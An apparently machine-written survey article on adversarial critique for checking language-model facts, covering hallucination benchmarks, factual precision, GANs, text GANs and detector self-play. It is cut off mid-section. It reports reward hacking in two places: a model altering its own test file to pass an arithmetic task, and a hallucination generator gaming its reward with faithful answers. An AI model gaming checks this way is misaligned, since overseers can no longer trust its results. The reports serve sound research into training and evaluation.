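# Adversarial critique between language models and its use for checking facts

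## What it means for one model to check another's facts

Adversarial critique is a method in which one language model looks for errors in text that another has written. The model that wrote the text is called the generator, and the model that checks it is called the critic. The critic returns a verdict ("this text contains a mistake"), points out a specific error ("the date in the last sentence is wrong") or writes a comment. Sometimes one model does both jobs, which researchers call self-critique. The method is adversarial because the critic succeeds when it finds an error, while the generator succeeds when its text has none.

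Adversarial critique began with generative adversarial networks, in which the critic, called the discriminator, estimates only whether a sample is real data or the generator's imitation. A sample can look real without being true, and with language models truth has become the more pressing concern. Critics also make mistakes, and they may lack the same information or have learned the same falsehood as the generator, in which case the error goes unnoticed.

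### Why fluent text can be false

A language model is a mathematical function that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. A program picks one of the likely tokens, appends it to the text, and runs the function again until the answer is complete. The function contains billions of weights, which are numbers that training adjusts so that the model gives high probability to the tokens that came next in an enormous collection of text.

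The weights come to hold a lot of knowledge this way, because predicting the word after "the capital of France is" requires it. But the procedure never looks a fact up, and a year that is off by two fits the grammar and tone of a sentence as well as the right year does. The right year gets most of the probability if the training text repeated the fact thousands of times. If the fact appeared only twice, the probability spreads over several plausible years, and the program still outputs one of them.

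The pattern of errors fits this account. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) had language models write short biographies and found that the share of correct claims in ChatGPT's output fell from 80% for the most written-about people to 16% for the most obscure. Obscurity still matters with newer models. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) asked them about artworks and research papers, some real but obscure and some invented. The models often declined to answer about the invented works but tended to give wrong answers about the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suspect that an obscure real work appears just enough in the training data to prompt a guess.

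The main part of *HalluHard* tests strong models on 950 opening questions about law, research, medicine and programming, and another model continues each conversation with two follow-up questions. The tested model must cite a source for its factual claims, and an automated checker fetches and reads the sources. A claim fails if its cited source does not exist or does not support it, so the failure rate includes true claims with bad citations. A programming answer fails if it contains a single invented package or function. The best configuration, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, had a failure rate of 30.2%, compared with 60.0% for the same model without web search.

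Newer models still make many errors on hard questions. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (October 2026), a test of factual recall, the most accurate model, Claude Fable 5.1, answered 68% of the questions correctly. Its net score, which rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and ignores refusals, was 46. This implies that it answered about 22% of the questions incorrectly. That is not an everyday error rate, because Artificial Analysis had removed the questions that models already found easy.

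Chatbots do better on everyday questions. The British fact-checking organisation Full Fact put the same 22 questions to five chatbots every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026 and found the answers usually right, according to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* (2026). But on 15 September DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. Several chatbots dated England's last major football trophy correctly to 2025 on some days and wrongly to 2022 on others. The chatbots gave right and wrong answers in the same confident tone, so a reader could not use tone to tell them apart.

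Checking facts concerns a model's accuracy, so finding an error does not show that the model lied. Scale Labs' *MASK*, a test of honesty, distinguishes accuracy, which is whether a model's beliefs match reality, from honesty, which is whether its statements match its beliefs.

### A biography with one wrong date

Suppose someone asks a generator for a four-sentence biography of Marie Curie and gets this:

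> Marie Curie was a physicist and chemist from Warsaw. She moved to Paris in 1891. She shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics with Pierre Curie and Henri Becquerel. In 1913 she won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

The chemistry prize came in 1911, but everything else is right. The example is invented, and a current model would be unlikely to get such a famous person's details wrong, but this type of error does occur. Min and colleagues found a biography of the fighter Glover Teixeira that dated his American citizenship to November 2023, while Wikipedia gives November 2020.

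The Curie biography's accuracy score depends on how much text is judged at a time. If the whole text counts as wrong because of one error, it scores zero, the same as a text that is wrong from start to finish. If each sentence is judged separately, it scores three out of four, but the fourth sentence is half right, since she did win the prize. In the ChatGPT biographies of 2023, 40% of sentences mixed supported and unsupported information in this way. FActScore therefore splits the text into claims that each contain one piece of information, which Min and colleagues call atomic facts.

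| Sentence | Single claims | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | She was a physicist. She was a chemist. She came from Warsaw. | 3 of 3 |
| 2 | She moved to Paris. The move took place in 1891. | 2 of 2 |
| 3 | She shared a Nobel Prize in Physics with Pierre Curie. She shared it with Henri Becquerel. It was the prize for 1903. | 3 of 3 |
| 4 | She won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry. She won it in 1913. | 1 of 2 |

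Factual precision is the share of these claims that are correct:

factual precision = correct claims / all claims = 9 / 10 = 90%

FActScore scores a model by averaging this share over many prompts, leaving out those the model declined to answer. Min and colleagues count a claim as correct only if a chosen source, in their case English Wikipedia, supports it.

The measure assumes that nobody can reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies because they satisfy these assumptions fairly well. But the second assumption is a convenience, since getting Curie's home city wrong counts as much as getting a year wrong, and the other two sometimes fail. When Min and colleagues examined 30 claims that human annotators had marked as unsupported, they found that three were annotation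 errors and that in one case Wikipedia was inconsistent and wrong.

A larger limitation is that factual precision doesn't measure what a text leaves out. Deleting the last sentence of the Curie biography raises its score from 90% to 100%, but the biography then omits a Nobel Prize. Training a generator for factual precision alone therefore rewards shorter output. Counting correct claims as well as incorrect ones guards against this. *RLAC* (2025), which describes a way of training generators against critics, reports both counts for four-sentence biographies. Before that training, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, averaged 12.65 correct claims and 5.53 incorrect ones, a factual precision of about 70%. Its text was almost twice as dense with claims as the Curie example.

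Splitting a text into claims and checking them by hand is slow, and Min and colleagues paid about $4 per biography for it. Their automated version retrieves passages from Wikipedia and has a language model decide whether they support each claim. Its average score came within 2 percentage points of the human score, but a checker can get the right total with wrong verdicts if it passes one false claim for every true claim it rejects. These errors matter much less for ranking generators than for correcting a particular text.

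### Factual errors and unfaithful claims

The wrong year is a factual error, meaning a false claim about the world. An unfaithful claim is one that contradicts or is not supported by a document the generator was supposed to follow, whether or not the claim is true. For example, if a short article on Curie's chemistry prize never mentions where she came from, a summary that adds "from Warsaw" is true but unfaithful. If the article misprints the year as 1913, a summary that repeats that year is faithful to the article but false.

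Researchers often call both kinds of failure hallucination, which makes published rates hard to compare. Some tests measure only faithfulness. The company Vectara has ranked models on faithfulness since 2023, using a detector, which is a critic trained to label claims as supported or unsupported by a given document. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* describes the ranking. *HalluHard* also tests whether sources support claims, but the generator picks the sources. One claim in it cited a real paper about the question set SimpleQA and said that the set covers "time-sensitive knowledge", but the paper requires answers that do not change over time. This kind of failure remained common even with web search. On research questions, search cut the share of GPT-5.2's claims with a faulty reference from 28.1% to 6.4%, while the share whose content the source did not support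 fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%.

Checking for faithfulness is easier than checking for factual errors, because the critic needs only the source text and the claim. The text can entail the claim, contradict it or leave it open. In an example from lecture slides at UMass Amherst, "I saw a red cat" entails "I saw a cat". "I saw a cat" leaves open whether the cat was red, so a summary that says it was red is unfaithful even if that happens to be true. To check for factual errors, the critic needs knowledge of the world, either retained from training or found in a source it can consult.

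### Critics and their neighbours

Critics are easy to confuse with other kinds of model that evaluate text. Given the Curie biography, a critic returns a specific objection, such as "the chemistry prize was not in 1913". A reward model returns a score, such as 0.7, without showing which claim lowered it. A judge picks the better of two biographies or grades one against a standard. A validator looks up the year in an outside source, such as Wikipedia, to settle whether the critic's objection is right. A debater argues for the side it is given, even if that side is "1913 is correct", and someone else has to decide who won.

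Papers do not use terms such as "judge" and "critic" consistently, so what a component returns and where it gets its information matter more than its name. The "judge" in *HalluHard*, for example, extracts claims, searches the web and reads the sources, which makes it a critic with a search engine.

Two questions sort most of the setups. Does the game change any model's weights? And does the critic see evidence from outside?

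| | No outside evidence | Outside evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Weights stay as they are | A model rereads its own draft and comments from memory | A critic compares the draft with a document or with search results |
| The game changes the weights | A generator trains on the verdicts of a critic that works from memory | A generator trains on complaints that a validator has confirmed or rejected |

If the weights stay fixed, critique can improve the current draft, but the improvement doesn't carry over to later ones. If the game changes the weights, the improvement does carry over, but so do the critic's mistakes. For example, a critic that accepts 1913 makes the generator slightly more likely to write 1913 again. Critics also differ in the evidence they are given. A blind critic gets only the output, while an informed critic also gets the material the output had to be consistent with. A blind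 critic can catch a biography that contradicts itself, but it can catch the wrong year in the Curie biography only if its weights store the right one.

When the weights do change, the training usually takes one of two forms. One is reinforcement learning, in which the generator produces an output, something else assigns it a number called the reward, and training adjusts the weights to make high-reward outputs more likely. The known danger is reward hacking, in which the reward rises but what it was meant to measure does not improve. Deleting the sentence about the chemistry prize would be a small example.

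Preference training uses pairs of outputs for the same prompt, one better and one worse, such as a Curie biography with the date 1911 and one with 1913. It raises the probability of the better output relative to the worse one. A common version, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains directly on the pairs without a separate reward model.

### Scoring the critic

A critic can make two kinds of mistake. It can let a false claim pass, which is a miss, or call a correct claim wrong, which is a false alarm. Suppose ten biographies like Curie's contain 100 claims in total, 10 of them false. If the critic objects to 12 claims and 8 of those are false, it has raised 4 false alarms, missed 2 false claims, and correctly left 86 claims alone.

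The critic's precision is the share of its objections that are right, 8 of 12 or 67%. (Factual precision is a property of the generator's text, and the two are easy to mix up.) Its recall is the share of the false claims that it found, 8 of 10 or 80%. F1 combines the two into one number, their harmonic mean, which stays low if either is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.73

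Simple accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, would be 94% here, but a critic that never objects would get 90%. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the share of false claims that the critic catches (80%) and the share of correct claims that it leaves alone (86 of 90, or 96%). The result is 88%, against 50% for the critic that never objects.

Monperrus (2026) tested language models on errors about his own life, where he could be certain of the truth, and reports an F1 of 0.93 for models that looked for known errors. F1 combines precision and recall, so critics that behave differently can get the same score. A critic with 93% precision and 93% recall would get 0.93, but so would one that finds every error and is wrong in about one objection out of eight. A person following up each objection would spend more time on false ones with the second critic.

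The critic's precision also depends on how many of the claims are false. Suppose the generator improves until only 1 claim in 100 is false, while the critic does not change. Out of 1,000 claims, 10 are now false. The critic catches 8 of them and wrongly objects to 44 of the 990 correct ones. Its balanced accuracy is still 88%, but its precision, the share of its objections that are right, has dropped from 67% to 15%.

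## Generative adversarial networks, where the idea began

In a generative adversarial network (GAN), two neural networks train against each other. The generator produces samples, such as pictures of faces, and the discriminator learns to tell them from real data. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues introduced the method in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014), where they compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. Many generative models of the time depended on probability calculations that took too much computing power to do exactly. A GAN avoids these calculations because its generator only has to produce samples.

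### How the two networks train

The generator G takes random numbers z and turns them into a sample G(z). The discriminator D takes a sample x and returns D(x), its estimate of the probability that x is real. Both networks train on the same quantity:

V(D, G) = average of log D(x) over real samples + average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over generated samples

The logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so V is highest when the discriminator gives real samples a probability near 1 and generated samples a probability near 0. Training changes the discriminator to raise V and the generator to lower it, which mathematicians write as min over G, max over D, and call a minimax game. The procedure alternates between the two networks:

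1. Draw a batch of real samples and a batch of generated ones.
2. Adjust the discriminator's weights slightly to raise V. Goodfellow and colleagues allow several such steps in a row but used one in their experiments.
3. Generate a new batch and adjust the generator's weights slightly to lower V, leaving the discriminator as it is.
4. Start again.

The generator never receives a real sample, so all its information about real data comes through the discriminator. Training adjusts the generator's weights using a gradient, which measures how fast V rises or falls as each weight changes slightly. To find it, the program first works out how V would change if each pixel of a generated picture were a little lighter or darker, and then which changes to the weights would produce those changes in the pixels.

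This creates a problem early in training, when generated samples are so bad that the discriminator rejects them with near certainty. Plotted against the discriminator's raw score, before its conversion into a probability, log(1 − D) is almost flat there, so the generator gets little guidance. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed training the generator to raise log D(G(z)) instead. If D is 0.01 for some sample, the slope with respect to the raw score has a magnitude of 0.01 under the original objective and 0.99 under the replacement.

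### What the best discriminator computes

Suppose there are only two possible outputs, A and B. Real data are A 80% of the time and B 20%, while the generator produces each half the time. A pool of 100 real and 100 generated samples then contains 130 A's, of which 80 are real, and 70 B's, of which 20 are real. The best possible discriminator gives A a probability of being real of 80/130, or 0.615, and B a probability of 20/70, or 0.286.

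The general formula follows the same reasoning. If p_data(x) is the probability of x in the real data and p_gen(x) its probability under the generator, then x contributes p_data log D + p_gen log(1 − D) to V. Setting the derivative with respect to D to zero gives

D(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_gen(x))

With these values the game in the example is worth

0.8 log 0.615 + 0.2 log 0.286 + 0.5 log(1 − 0.615) + 0.5 log(1 − 0.286) = −1.285

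The generator can lower this value by producing A more often, because the discriminator gives A a higher probability of being real. When the generator produces 80% A and 20% B, the pool contains equal numbers of real and generated samples of each kind. The discriminator's best output is then 0.5 for both, and the value falls to 2 log 0.5 = −log 4, or about −1.386.

Goodfellow and colleagues prove that no generator can get below this against an optimal discriminator. When they insert the formula for D into V, they get

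V = −log 4 + 2 × JSD(p_data, p_gen)

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. It is never negative and is zero only when the distributions are identical, so the ideal generator reproduces the data distribution exactly. In the example, the divergence starts at about 0.051, and adding twice that to −1.386 gives the −1.285 above.

### Resemblance and truth

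Let A be 1911, the year Marie Curie won her chemistry prize, and let B be 1913. Suppose, unrealistically, that a fifth of the training texts give the year as 1913. The ideal generator then writes 1913 in a fifth of its biographies, and the discriminator gives both years a 0.5 probability of coming from the training texts, so training does not remove the error.

A generator that always writes the correct year actually does worse, as the value of the game against an optimal discriminator shows (lower is better for the generator):

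| Generator writes 1911 | D(1911) | D(1913) | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% of the time | 1.000 | 0.167 | −0.541 |
| 50% | 0.615 | 0.286 | −1.285 |
| 80% | 0.500 | 0.500 | −1.386 |
| 100% | 0.444 | 1.000 | −1.237 |

A generative adversarial network rewards its generator for resembling the training data, so it rewards truth only as far as the data are true. Suppose half the training texts on a subject repeat a common mistake. A generator that never makes the mistake will score worse than one that makes it half the time, because the discriminator can learn that any text containing the mistake is real.

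Imitating the texts can still make a generator more accurate. If four fifths of them give the right year, a generator that starts out right half the time will be right four fifths of the time once it reaches the optimum, but training then keeps it at that level. Cleaning the data would remove the limit, since a generator that perfectly imitated correct texts would also be correct, but then the person who cleaned the data would have done the fact-checking.

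### A dispute over who came first

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist at the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA, maintains that he published the principle long before GANs appeared. His 2019 paper, *Generative Adversarial Networks are Special Cases of Artificial Curiosity (1990)*, describes a system in which one network chooses actions and another predicts their effects. The first network is rewarded for the second's prediction errors, so it learns to choose actions whose effects the second can't yet predict. To turn this into a GAN, he restricts the action to producing a single pattern and has the environment return 1 if the pattern belongs to a given set and 0 otherwise. He also describes a closely related method from 1991, predictability minimization, in which an encoder maximises the error of a network that predicts parts of the encoder's code.

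The first version of Goodfellow and colleagues' paper cites none of this work. One published response to the claim that the two methods are related was that predictability minimization is not a minimax game. Schmidhuber rejects this because the encoder maximises the same quantity that the predictor minimises.

He is right that the earlier systems share the central structure of a GAN, but "special case" seems a little strong. His environment returns 1 if a pattern belongs to the set, while a discriminator trains on labels that mark each sample as real or generated. In the Curie example, both years occur in the real data, so the environment would return 1 for either, and the predictor could not learn how often each one appears. The difference hardly matters for images, because a generated picture almost never matches a training picture pixel for pixel.

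A system that Schmidhuber built in 1997 is closer to fact-checking than a GAN is. Two programs bet on the yes-or-no outcome of an experiment. The system then runs the experiment, and the result determines which program's prediction was correct, regardless of what earlier data looked like. The winner receives a reward taken from the loser.

### Collapse and instability

The proof that the generator ends up matching the data assumes that training can adjust the generator's probabilities directly and that the discriminator reaches its optimum after every adjustment. In practice, training changes a network's weights, and each change affects many probabilities at once. Goodfellow noted in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) that the convergence results therefore do not apply to deep networks.

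One common failure is mode collapse, in which the generator produces only a few of the kinds of output found in the data. Goodfellow and colleagues called it "the Helvetica scenario" and warned that it happens when the generator trains too much between updates of the discriminator. In the table, the discriminator at an even split rates 1911 as more likely to be real, so a generator that trains for long against this fixed discriminator moves to 1911 entirely. Once the discriminator is updated, it gives 1911 a 0.444 probability of being real and 1913 a probability of 1. The generator then does best by writing only 1913, after which the discriminator rates 1911 higher again. This cycle can repeat indefinitely without the generator settling at 80%.

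Real training takes small steps and is less extreme, but it has the same difficulty. Each network trains against an opponent that keeps changing, so progress against the current version may be useless against later ones. Holding the discriminator at its optimum doesn't solve the problem either, since a discriminator that rejects everything the generator produces gives it almost no gradient to follow.

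### Why text was harder than images

Pixels vary continuously, so if a slightly darker pixel would make a picture look more real, training can darken it slightly. Text is made of discrete tokens, and training can't move "1913" slightly toward "1911". The generator's probabilities vary continuously, but the program then has to pick a token. A small change in the probabilities usually leaves the pick unchanged and occasionally switches it to a different token, so the discriminator's gradient can't pass through this step to the generator's weights.

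The discriminator also works on finished texts. If it rejects a sentence of twenty words, its verdict doesn't show which word was to blame.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SeqGAN*, dealt with both problems by using reinforcement learning. The reward is the discriminator's estimate of how likely a finished text is to be real. This method needs only a score for the text, not a gradient through it. To judge a token in mid-sentence, the program completes the sentence several times from that point and averages the discriminator's scores. For example, if four completions of "In 1911 she" score 0.6, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.5, the token "she" gets a reward of 0.55.

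Yu and colleagues first trained SeqGAN's generator in the ordinary way, by maximum likelihood, which means adjusting the weights to give real text a high probability. They then began the adversarial training. They reported better results than maximum likelihood alone on artificial sequences and on all three kinds of real material they tried (poems, speeches and music). The measures for the real material included the judgement of human experts.

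### Ordinary training did better

Researchers developed text GANs partly to address exposure bias, a mismatch between how a language model is ordinarily trained and how it is used. The model trains on real text, but in use it continues its own output, so an early mistake can leave it continuing text unlike what it trained on. A GAN's generator trains on its own output.

Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues (2018), in *Language GANs Falling Short*, found that this advantage did not make up for the difficulties of adversarial training. They compared text GANs with ordinary models at different temperatures. Temperature controls how strongly a program favours likely tokens. At 1 the program follows the model's probabilities, below 1 it picks likely tokens more often, and at 0 it always picks the most likely one. Lower temperatures give better sentences but less variety.

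Their first comparison used an artificial test from *SeqGAN*, in which a fixed network plays the part of the true source of text. The score measures how improbable the generated text is under that source, so lower is better:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| SeqGAN | 8.74 |
| LeakGAN, a later text GAN | 7.04 |
| Ordinary model, temperature 1 | 9.40 |
| Ordinary model, temperature 0.4 | 5.50 |
| Ordinary model, temperature 0.001 | 4.58 |

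The GANs lost their advantage when the ordinary model's temperature was lowered. The test was also flawed because it measured quality but not variety. At temperature 0, a model that Caccia and colleagues trained on news produced the same sentence about a company's share price every time, and such a model can still score very well on the test.

Caccia and colleagues therefore measured quality and variety together over a range of temperatures, and ordinary models did better than the GANs throughout. Their own GAN had an advantage in the comparison, because they tried 300 configurations of it and only 50 of the ordinary model. They also found that most of the official GAN programs were prone to extreme mode collapse, which made published results hard to reproduce.

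Lowering the temperature can make a model's output more or less accurate. At temperature 0.5, a model that gives 1911 a probability of 80% and 1913 a probability of 20% writes 1911 about 94% of the time. This reduces errors if 1911 is correct and increases them if it is wrong.

One possible defence of text GANs was that they relied too heavily on ordinary training before adversarial training began. *Training Language GANs from Scratch* (de Masson d'Autume, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) removed that stage. Its discriminator scored each token as the sentence grew, which gave the generator useful feedback even when the whole sentence was plainly fake. Large batches made the gradient estimates less noisy and helped keep the discriminator from overfitting.

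The resulting GAN was comparable to an ordinary model on measures of quality and variety, but its perplexity was much worse, at 154 against 42. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between at each step when it predicts real text. It favours ordinary models, which train on nearly the same measure, but the popular alternatives were also flawed. A crude model that looked only at the previous four words scored 20.67 on BLEU, which counts short word sequences shared with real text. Real training text scored almost the same, 20.73, even though the crude model's sentences were very poor.

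Alvarez-Melis, Garg and Kalai (2022), in *Why GANs are overkill for NLP*, give a deeper reason for the disappointing results. They argue that making text hard to distinguish from real text is a roundabout way of maximising likelihood. Their simplest example is a model that stores only how often each word occurs. Maximum likelihood sets these frequencies by counting words in real text. An adversarial method would generate text, detect that "the" appears too rarely, raise its probability and repeat. If this process converged, it would reach the same frequencies as counting.

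They extend this to a broad family called log-linear models, which includes the final layer of a typical language model. Each such model has features, such as whether a text contains 1911, and a weight for each feature. The gradient of the likelihood objective for a weight is the feature's average in generated text minus its average in real text. That difference also measures how well the feature separates the two. If 1911 appears in half the generated texts and 80% of the real ones, the difference is −0.3, and ordinary training raises the weight without needing a discriminator to find the difference.

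The equivalence requires models and discriminators of similar power. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues give a counterexample in which a model must describe human ages as evenly spread from 0 to some maximum. Maximum likelihood must set the maximum at 119, the age of the oldest living person, because any lower value would give that person zero probability. The model then puts a sixth of humanity at 100 or older, which anyone could recognise as wrong. A lower maximum would look more realistic.

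A GAN's main advantage, that it can be trained without calculating the probability of an output, was of little use for language models. That probability can be hard to calculate for a whole image, but a language model gets the probability of a text by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. Abandoning GANs did not solve the Curie problem, because maximum likelihood has the same optimum in that example, 80% for 1911 and 20% for 1913.

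### Discriminators return

Discriminators have since returned as an addition to reinforcement learning, in settings where something else already checks the answer. *Generative Adversarial Reasoner* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses one to improve mathematical reasoning. The generator writes out its reasoning before it answers, and a program cuts it into slices of about 320 tokens at most. The discriminator, also a language model, judges whether each slice is sound. The generator's reward is the share of slices that pass, plus one point if the final answer matches the answer key.

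The discriminator trains on two rewards of its own. The GAN objective rewards it for telling the generator's slices from slices of reference solutions. An alignment reward is added when its verdicts on the slices agree with whether the final answer was correct. This second reward ties the verdicts to correctness as well as resemblance, but only loosely, since a sound step can appear in a solution that later goes wrong.

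Liu and colleagues tested the method on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American school students. A small model based on Qwen improved from 54.0% to 61.3%, and one based on Llama from 43.7% to 53.7%. For the Qwen model they also measured what each part contributed:

| Training | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 54.0% |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers only | 56.3% |
| With an off-the-shelf critic that stays fixed | 56.7% |
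| With a critic prepared for judging slices, also fixed | 58.6% |
| With a discriminator that keeps training, alignment reward only | 59.4% |
| The same, GAN reward only | 60.2% |
| The same, both rewards | 61.3% |

Ordinary reinforcement learning accounts for 2.3 points of the 7.3-point gain. Preparing the critic to judge short slices adds about as much, and training it alongside the generator adds another 2.7. Only that last gain supports the adversarial part of the method. It amounts to less than one problem on a 30-problem test, though Liu and colleagues averaged over 30 runs.

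In a separate experiment, they trained the discriminator to tell Gemini's reasoning from DeepSeek's, then used it to train the generator. Human experts could distinguish the generator's reasoning from Gemini's 82.3% of the time before this training and 55.9% of the time after it, which is close to guessing. The GAN reward is evidently good at transferring a style, whether or not the reasoning is sound.

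Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, separate style from correctness more strictly by multiplying the two signals. An output that fails an outside check gets no reward, however well it imitates the example solutions. If it passes, its reward is the discriminator's estimate of how likely it is to have come from those solutions rather than from the generator.

One of their tasks was fixing faulty programs, using automatic tests to check the results. Training with both the tests and the discriminator raised the share of successful fixes from 50% to 65% while keeping the edits about as small as those of human programmers. Reinforcement learning on the tests alone was about as accurate, but the model tended to rewrite the whole program. When Damani and colleagues removed the tests and kept only the discriminator, the edits stayed small but accuracy did not improve.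 They conclude that a small edit is easy to recognise from examples, while correctness is only implicit in them. This is direct evidence, at least for code, that rewarding outputs for resembling examples does not necessarily make them more correct.

Resemblance was more useful against cheating. In an arithmetic puzzle, the model had to return its solution together with the file that tested it, so it could pass by altering the file. Reinforcement learning on the test result alone led the model to cheat, and variants that first imitated the example solutions still cheated more than 96% of the time. With the discriminator, the model cheated 1% of the time, and true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%. Cheating became more common early in training and then almost disappeared. Damani and colleagues suggest this was probably because the discriminator began to treat cheating as a sign that a solution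 came from the generator.

A tenth of the example solutions also contained cheating, so a perfect imitator would have cheated more often than this model did. Training can depart from perfect imitation in a helpful way, but the objective doesn't guarantee it. The old instability also remains. On a story-writing task, a discriminator given full stories relied heavily on their length, and the generator's stories swung between long and short. Damani and colleagues made training steadier by giving the discriminator summaries instead.

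None of these experiments, from *SeqGAN* onwards, measured factual accuracy. The recent ones had answer keys or automatic tests for mathematics and code, but neither exists for a biography. To use an adversarial game for facts, researchers need another way to establish what is true. They can either train the discriminator on claims labelled true or false or have a validator rule on the critic's objections.

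## Training a fact-checker against a model that writes falsehoods

A critic can learn to recognise false claims from examples that people have labelled, but it needs thousands of them and labelling is slow. A generator can supply more examples without as much human labelling by writing falsehoods on purpose. The critic tries to catch them, and training rewards the generator for those that are hard to catch. Most users of generative adversarial networks (GANs) train the discriminator to improve the generator, but here the aim is a better critic.

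The generator's output is hard to label correctly because a model instructed to write falsehoods sometimes writes something true. A critic trained to treat those true statements as false learns to reject true claims.

### Early attempts

In *Detecting Deceptive Reviews using Generative Adversarial Networks*, Aghakhani, Machiry and colleagues (2018) presented FakeGAN, a system for detecting fake hotel reviews. They believed they were the first to use a GAN for the sake of its discriminator. They used 800 favourable reviews of 20 Chicago hotels, half from established TripAdvisor users and half from people paid to write fake ones.

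FakeGAN has two discriminators. The main one separates the TripAdvisor reviews from all others, and the second separates the paid writers' reviews from the generator's. The generator's reward is the sum of their scores, so it does best with reviews that resemble a paid writer's work but still pass as honest. The main discriminator reached an accuracy of 89.1%, compared with 84% at best without the second. But adversarial training brought no improvement over ordinary training on the labelled reviews, which had already reached about 89.8% with an earlier method.

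The discriminator learned to tell two groups of writers apart. It had no information about the hotels. A review counted as truthful if a real guest wrote it and deceptive if a paid writer did, even when the guest misremembered the number of pools or the paid writer happened to describe the pool correctly.

Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, worked with whole news articles. Their generator, Grover, writes an article to fit a given headline, date and news site. Human raters gave propaganda articles an average trustworthiness score of 2.19 out of 3 in the original and 2.42 after Grover rewrote them. A discriminator built from Grover distinguished Grover's articles from human-written ones with 92% accuracy, compared with 73% for the best existing alternatives. Part of that gap was due to model size. Among models with about 355 million weights, Grover's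 discriminator scored 79.5% and one built from GPT-2 scored 70.1%.

The discriminator seems to have relied on a statistical trace in Grover's text. At each step, the program running Grover discarded the least likely words, which together held about 4% of the probability, and picked from the rest. If human writers, who have no such limit, use one of the discarded words 4% of the time, the probability that a 100-word passage contains none of them is 0.96^100, or less than 2%. A discriminator built from Grover can estimate well which words were discarded and detect that they never appear.

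This trace is the same in true and false articles, so the discriminator would flag an accurate article written by a machine and pass a false one written by a human. Zellers and colleagues acknowledged that their discriminators mainly used "distributional features rather than evidence". They also described an arms race between the two sides, but did not retrain Grover to evade the discriminator.

FEVER is a collection of claims for testing fact-checking systems, each labeled by whether Wikipedia supports it, refutes it or doesn't settle it. In the FEVER 2.0 contest of 2019, research teams submitted claims designed to make other teams' systems fail, and the resulting test set has 1,174 claims. These attacks targeted fact-checking directly, but they came from the contestants rather than from a model that kept adapting to its opponent.

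Hatua, Mukherjee and Verma (2021) tried to generate such material automatically in *Claim Verification using a Multi-GAN based Model*. They used one generator and discriminator for supported claims, another pair for refuted claims and a third for the labels. The discriminator for refuted claims, for example, learned to tell real refuted claims from imitations. This again tests resemblance, so an imitation can pass without being false. Only the third pair had to connect a claim with a verdict.

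The system's F1 was 0.65 on both the original FEVER test and FEVER 2.0, higher than that of any other method in the comparison. On FEVER 2.0, its precision was 0.49 and its recall was 0.97. Hatua and colleagues left out claims that Wikipedia neither supports nor refutes, so about half of the remaining claims were supported. If "supported" is the class they scored, a program that always answers "supported" would get a precision of 0.50, a recall of 1 and an F1 of about 0.66. The system may have learned little more than to answer "supported", which was correct for 73% of its training claims. The other methods also set a low standard. A classifier based on the language model BERT scored 0.44, less than the 0.50 expected from tossing a coin.

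### Hallucination Self-Play

*Hallucination Self-Play* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, July 2026) presents a method for training a detector to find unfaithful claims. It combines labels about content with a generator that adapts. Detectors are often trained on falsehoods from a generator that never changes, and Yang and colleagues argue that these soon become too easy for the detector to learn from.

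The generator and the detector start as copies of the same small language model. The generator receives a question and some passages, with instructions to write a confident answer that contradicts the passages or adds something they don't support. The detector receives the passages and an answer, and lists the parts of the answer that the passages don't support. An empty list means the detector accepts the answer.

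Before the game begins, the detector trains on RAGTruth, a set of model-written texts in which people have marked the unsupported parts. One version of the detector lists the unsupported parts immediately, while the other writes out its reasoning first. RAGTruth contains no reasoning, so Yang and colleagues had the model make many attempts and kept those that found every marked part.

Training then alternates between the two models:

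1. The detector stays fixed while the generator answers questions from HotpotQA, a collection of questions with passages and correct answers. Reinforcement learning rewards the generator for unfaithful answers that the detector finds hard to catch.
2. The generator stays fixed and writes a new batch, from which a filter keeps only the answers that earn a positive reward.
3. The original model writes an equal number of faithful answers, and a program discards those that disagree with HotpotQA's correct answers.
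4. The detector trains on the mixture and gets a reward of 1 for each correct verdict and 0 for each wrong one.
5. The next round starts with the improved detector.

To measure how hard an answer is to catch, the program runs the detector on it ten times, with enough randomness for the verdicts to differ. The reward is 1 minus the share of runs in which the detector catches the answer, or zero if it never does:

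| Detector catches the answer | Generator's reward |
|---|---|
| 10 times in 10 | 0 |
| 7 times | 0.3 |
| 3 times | 0.7 |
| Once | 0.9 |
| Never | 0 |

The detector can't learn from an answer that always escapes it, as in the last row. Training compares several of its attempts at the same example and makes the better ones more likely, so if every attempt fails, there is nothing to reinforce. The most useful falsehoods are those the detector catches occasionally.

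### How the generator cheated

The program labels everything the generator writes as unfaithful, because the generator was instructed to write something unfaithful. The generator can therefore earn a high reward by writing something faithful instead. Suppose the passages give 1911 as the year of Marie Curie's chemistry prize. If the generator writes 1913, the detector might object in eight runs out of ten, and the generator gets a reward of 0.2. If it writes 1911, the detector might mistakenly object in one run and correctly accept the answer in the other nine. The program counts those nine acceptances as failures by the detector, so the generator gets a reward of 0.9.

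This formula rewards a true answer only if the detector sometimes wrongly objects to it. Once such answers enter the training data with the label "unfaithful", training rewards the detector for repeating those false alarms.

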